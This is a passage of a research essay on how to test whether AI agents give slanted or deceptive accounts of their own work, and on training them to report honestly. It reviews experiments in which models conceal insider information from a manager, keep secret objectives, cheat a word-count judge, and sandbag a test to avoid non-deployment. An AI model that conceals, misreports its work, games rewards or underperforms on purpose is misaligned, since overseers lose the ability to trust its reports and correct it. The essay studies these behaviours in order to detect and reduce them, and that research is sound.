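Another control is to tell the agent that someone will check its account against the log and that only accuracy counts. As with rewards for people, this should help most if it comes before the agent writes its notes. If it came only afterwards, it could remove at most the 22% of the first agent's effect that arose in reporting.

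*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) provides some evidence that removing pressure helps. The benchmark puts models in situations that encourage them to contradict what they believe. The models were then asked whether they had lied, using prompts meant to remove the pressure, such as by taking the model out of its role. Their replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. That figure covers honest and dishonest original answers together, so it doesn't show what share of their lies the models admitted.

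An instruction to be accurate may make an agent more likely to say yes to any item on the recognition test. Its hit rate would then rise even if it knew no more than before. Researchers should repeat the test under the new instruction and check whether false alarms rise too.

A model may also ignore or misunderstand a promise of reward, since the promise is just a sentence in the prompt. Shkolnikov ran into this problem in an experiment on lying.

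### Falsehoods that pay and falsehoods that don't

In Shkolnikov's experiment, a model plays Alpha, an automated system that trades shares. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger, buys the shares and makes a profit. Its manager, Amy, then asks, "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" The tip is still in the model's context, so forgetting can't explain a false answer. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favored yes or no before the software selected an answer.

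A model might prefer the false answer because it has misread the text. To separate error from deception, Shkolnikov varied whether lying was profitable. In one version, Alpha loses its profit if its report names the confidential source. In the other, it loses its profit if the report doesn't name the source. A model that lies for profit should conceal the source more in the first version, while a model that is mistaken should conceal it about equally in both.

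The comparison failed because, in the conditions that mattered, the models did not answer reliably enough when Shkolnikov asked whether naming the source would make Alpha lose its gains. If a model hasn't understood the payoff, its behavior can't show whether the payoff motivates it, so Shkolnikov reports the results but does not interpret them as evidence about payoffs. The database experiment would need the same kind of check, such as asking each copy what its next job is and which database it would help to promote.

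Changing whether Amy already knew about the tip did have an effect. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was on average 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B, and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B, when she didn't know than when she did. The difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" meant admitting the tip, but only 8 points and 1 point when "no" did. A follow-up experiment didn't establish that the models were responding to what Amy believed.

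Researchers could borrow this idea by telling some copies of the database agent that the reader already has the log. If those copies then mention more of the incongruent items, they must have had the information all along. The change would not show that they had intended to mislead anyone, since they might only have become more careful.

### Goals from a prompt and goals from training

A goal stated in a prompt is easy to assign at random, but the agent may treat it as an instruction about what to write. An agent told to "persuade the company to adopt X" may write a one-sided account without any change in what it can remember.

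Shkolnikov's results give some reason to worry about this. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profit. The same instruction increased it by 3 points when concealment cost money, although a model pursuing that goal should have concealed less. The corresponding increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. This analysis was exploratory and relied on the payoff conditions that had failed their checks. In another test, spelling out a deceptive tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving only the goal and the circumstances.

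Researchers can train copies to have opposite preferences, as Howe and Carroll did with safe and risky options, so that the prompt doesn't need to mention them. But training may change beliefs along with goals. A copy that now believes X is the better database has good reason to guess that it considered more arguments for X, so researchers would need to measure each copy's opinion of the databases as well as its behaviour. If prompts and training produced a similar slant, neither the wording of the prompt nor a change in beliefs would explain it well on its own.

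The results of training also vary by chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The admission rate varied 3.9 times as much as the success rate.

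The researchers also restarted training ten times from the same saved point, changing only the random choices that followed. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. The admissions came in the same response as the failed attempt, so the variation did not come from memory.

With one trained copy per goal, a 20-point difference could therefore be an accident of training. The database experiment partly protects against this by comparing congruent and incongruent items within each account, so a copy that admits or mentions less of everything won't create a gap. But a copy could still come to mention X items more often by chance. Researchers should train many copies for each goal and treat each training run, rather than each answer, as one observation.

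### What evidence from inside a model would have to show

Suppose a cause that wasn't in the agent's log moved it towards X, and the agent left that cause out of its accounts equally often under both goals. The agent may never have had access to the cause, or it may have known about it and never reported it. Researchers would have to look at the agent's activations to tell which, and such evidence is easy to misread.

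Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for measuring goal-linked distortion. The experiment behind the proposal added a sentence to multiple-choice questions, saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. In three open models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations cited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. When an explanation omits the expert, the model might still be drawing on the added sentence internally, or it might be inventing a reason from the answer alone.

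Researchers often support claims about internal causes by finding a few components that account for most of an effect, by copying activations from one stage of processing into another, or by finding a pattern of activations that reveals the cause. Eftekharizadeh argues that each result could arise for reasons unrelated to the particular cause. The remedy is to repeat the procedure with the cause's identity removed, and count as evidence only the amount by which the original result exceeds the repeated one.

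Copying activations shows why a control is necessary. Copying them from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying them from a conversation in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from the copying itself, regardless of what the expert had said.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a pattern of activations very accurately identified which option the expert had named. Erasing this pattern shifted the model's next-word probabilities more than erasing a random pattern did, but the shift was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. When Eftekharizadeh derived another pattern in the same way from scrambled labels, it reproduced 61% to 76% of that shift. The standard allows less than half, so the result failed.

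A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one measure. But the edits to its activations were about three times as large as those in one control condition and about twelve times as large as those in the other, so their size could explain the result. The experiment also couldn't separate which option the expert had named from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that internal use of the sentence is "not established", since the models could have used it in ways these tests did not cover.

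The same standard would apply to evidence from an agent's internal activations that a goal had distorted its account. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activations for "promote X" and showed that erasing it made the account more balanced. They would also have to derive a pattern from copies of the agent whose goals they had randomly relabelled, and erase that pattern with an edit of the same size. If the account became just as balanced, the first result would not be evidence that the goal had distorted it.

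### Training models to report honestly

Developers can also try to remove the bias by training. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective, such as tutoring a user while trying to get their email address, and instructed it to keep the objective confidential. They asked it directly about hidden objectives and graded its answers with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model admits every hidden objective and never invents one, and 0 if it makes no correct admissions. The untrained model scored 0 and the trained one 0.98. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the untrained one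 revealed none.

Such simple training produced a striking change, but the model did not have to recall its secret objective, which was in instructions it could still read. Li and colleagues also point out that the model admitted what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. The models completed their secret objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, so a model that accurately admitted its objective could still be giving a wrong account of what it did.

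OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests a way to reward honesty directly. A model gives its answer, then writes a separate "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault never reduces the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to hide faults.

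OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

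Another result better supports the idea behind the method. The researchers trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to cheat by labelling sentences with false word counts, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. Admitting the fault was apparently easier than defending it. OpenAI found that failed confessions mostly reflected confusion about the instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

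In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely, when it had misbehaved, to state plainly that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour. It made little difference when the model had not misbehaved.

Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Some models deliberately do badly on such tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. The researchers regard these as borderline cases, but an introspective report should include the model's reason.

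OpenAI's experiments did not test recall either. The model confesses about its last answer, and Barak and colleagues say it can draw on all its internal reasoning from that answer as it does so. They would like to know whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's, but they leave that for later. Such a comparison would be a version of the other-model control in the database experiment.

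Honesty training may fail once a model loses access to its original reasoning, because a model with slanted notes could confess everything it knows and still give a slanted account. To test this, researchers could let a trained model finish a long task, delete the log so that only its notes remain, and then ask for a confession. They would also need to reward honest note-taking in some runs and not in others. Training only the confession might make the model report its notes without slant, but the notes would still lack the items that conflict with its goal.
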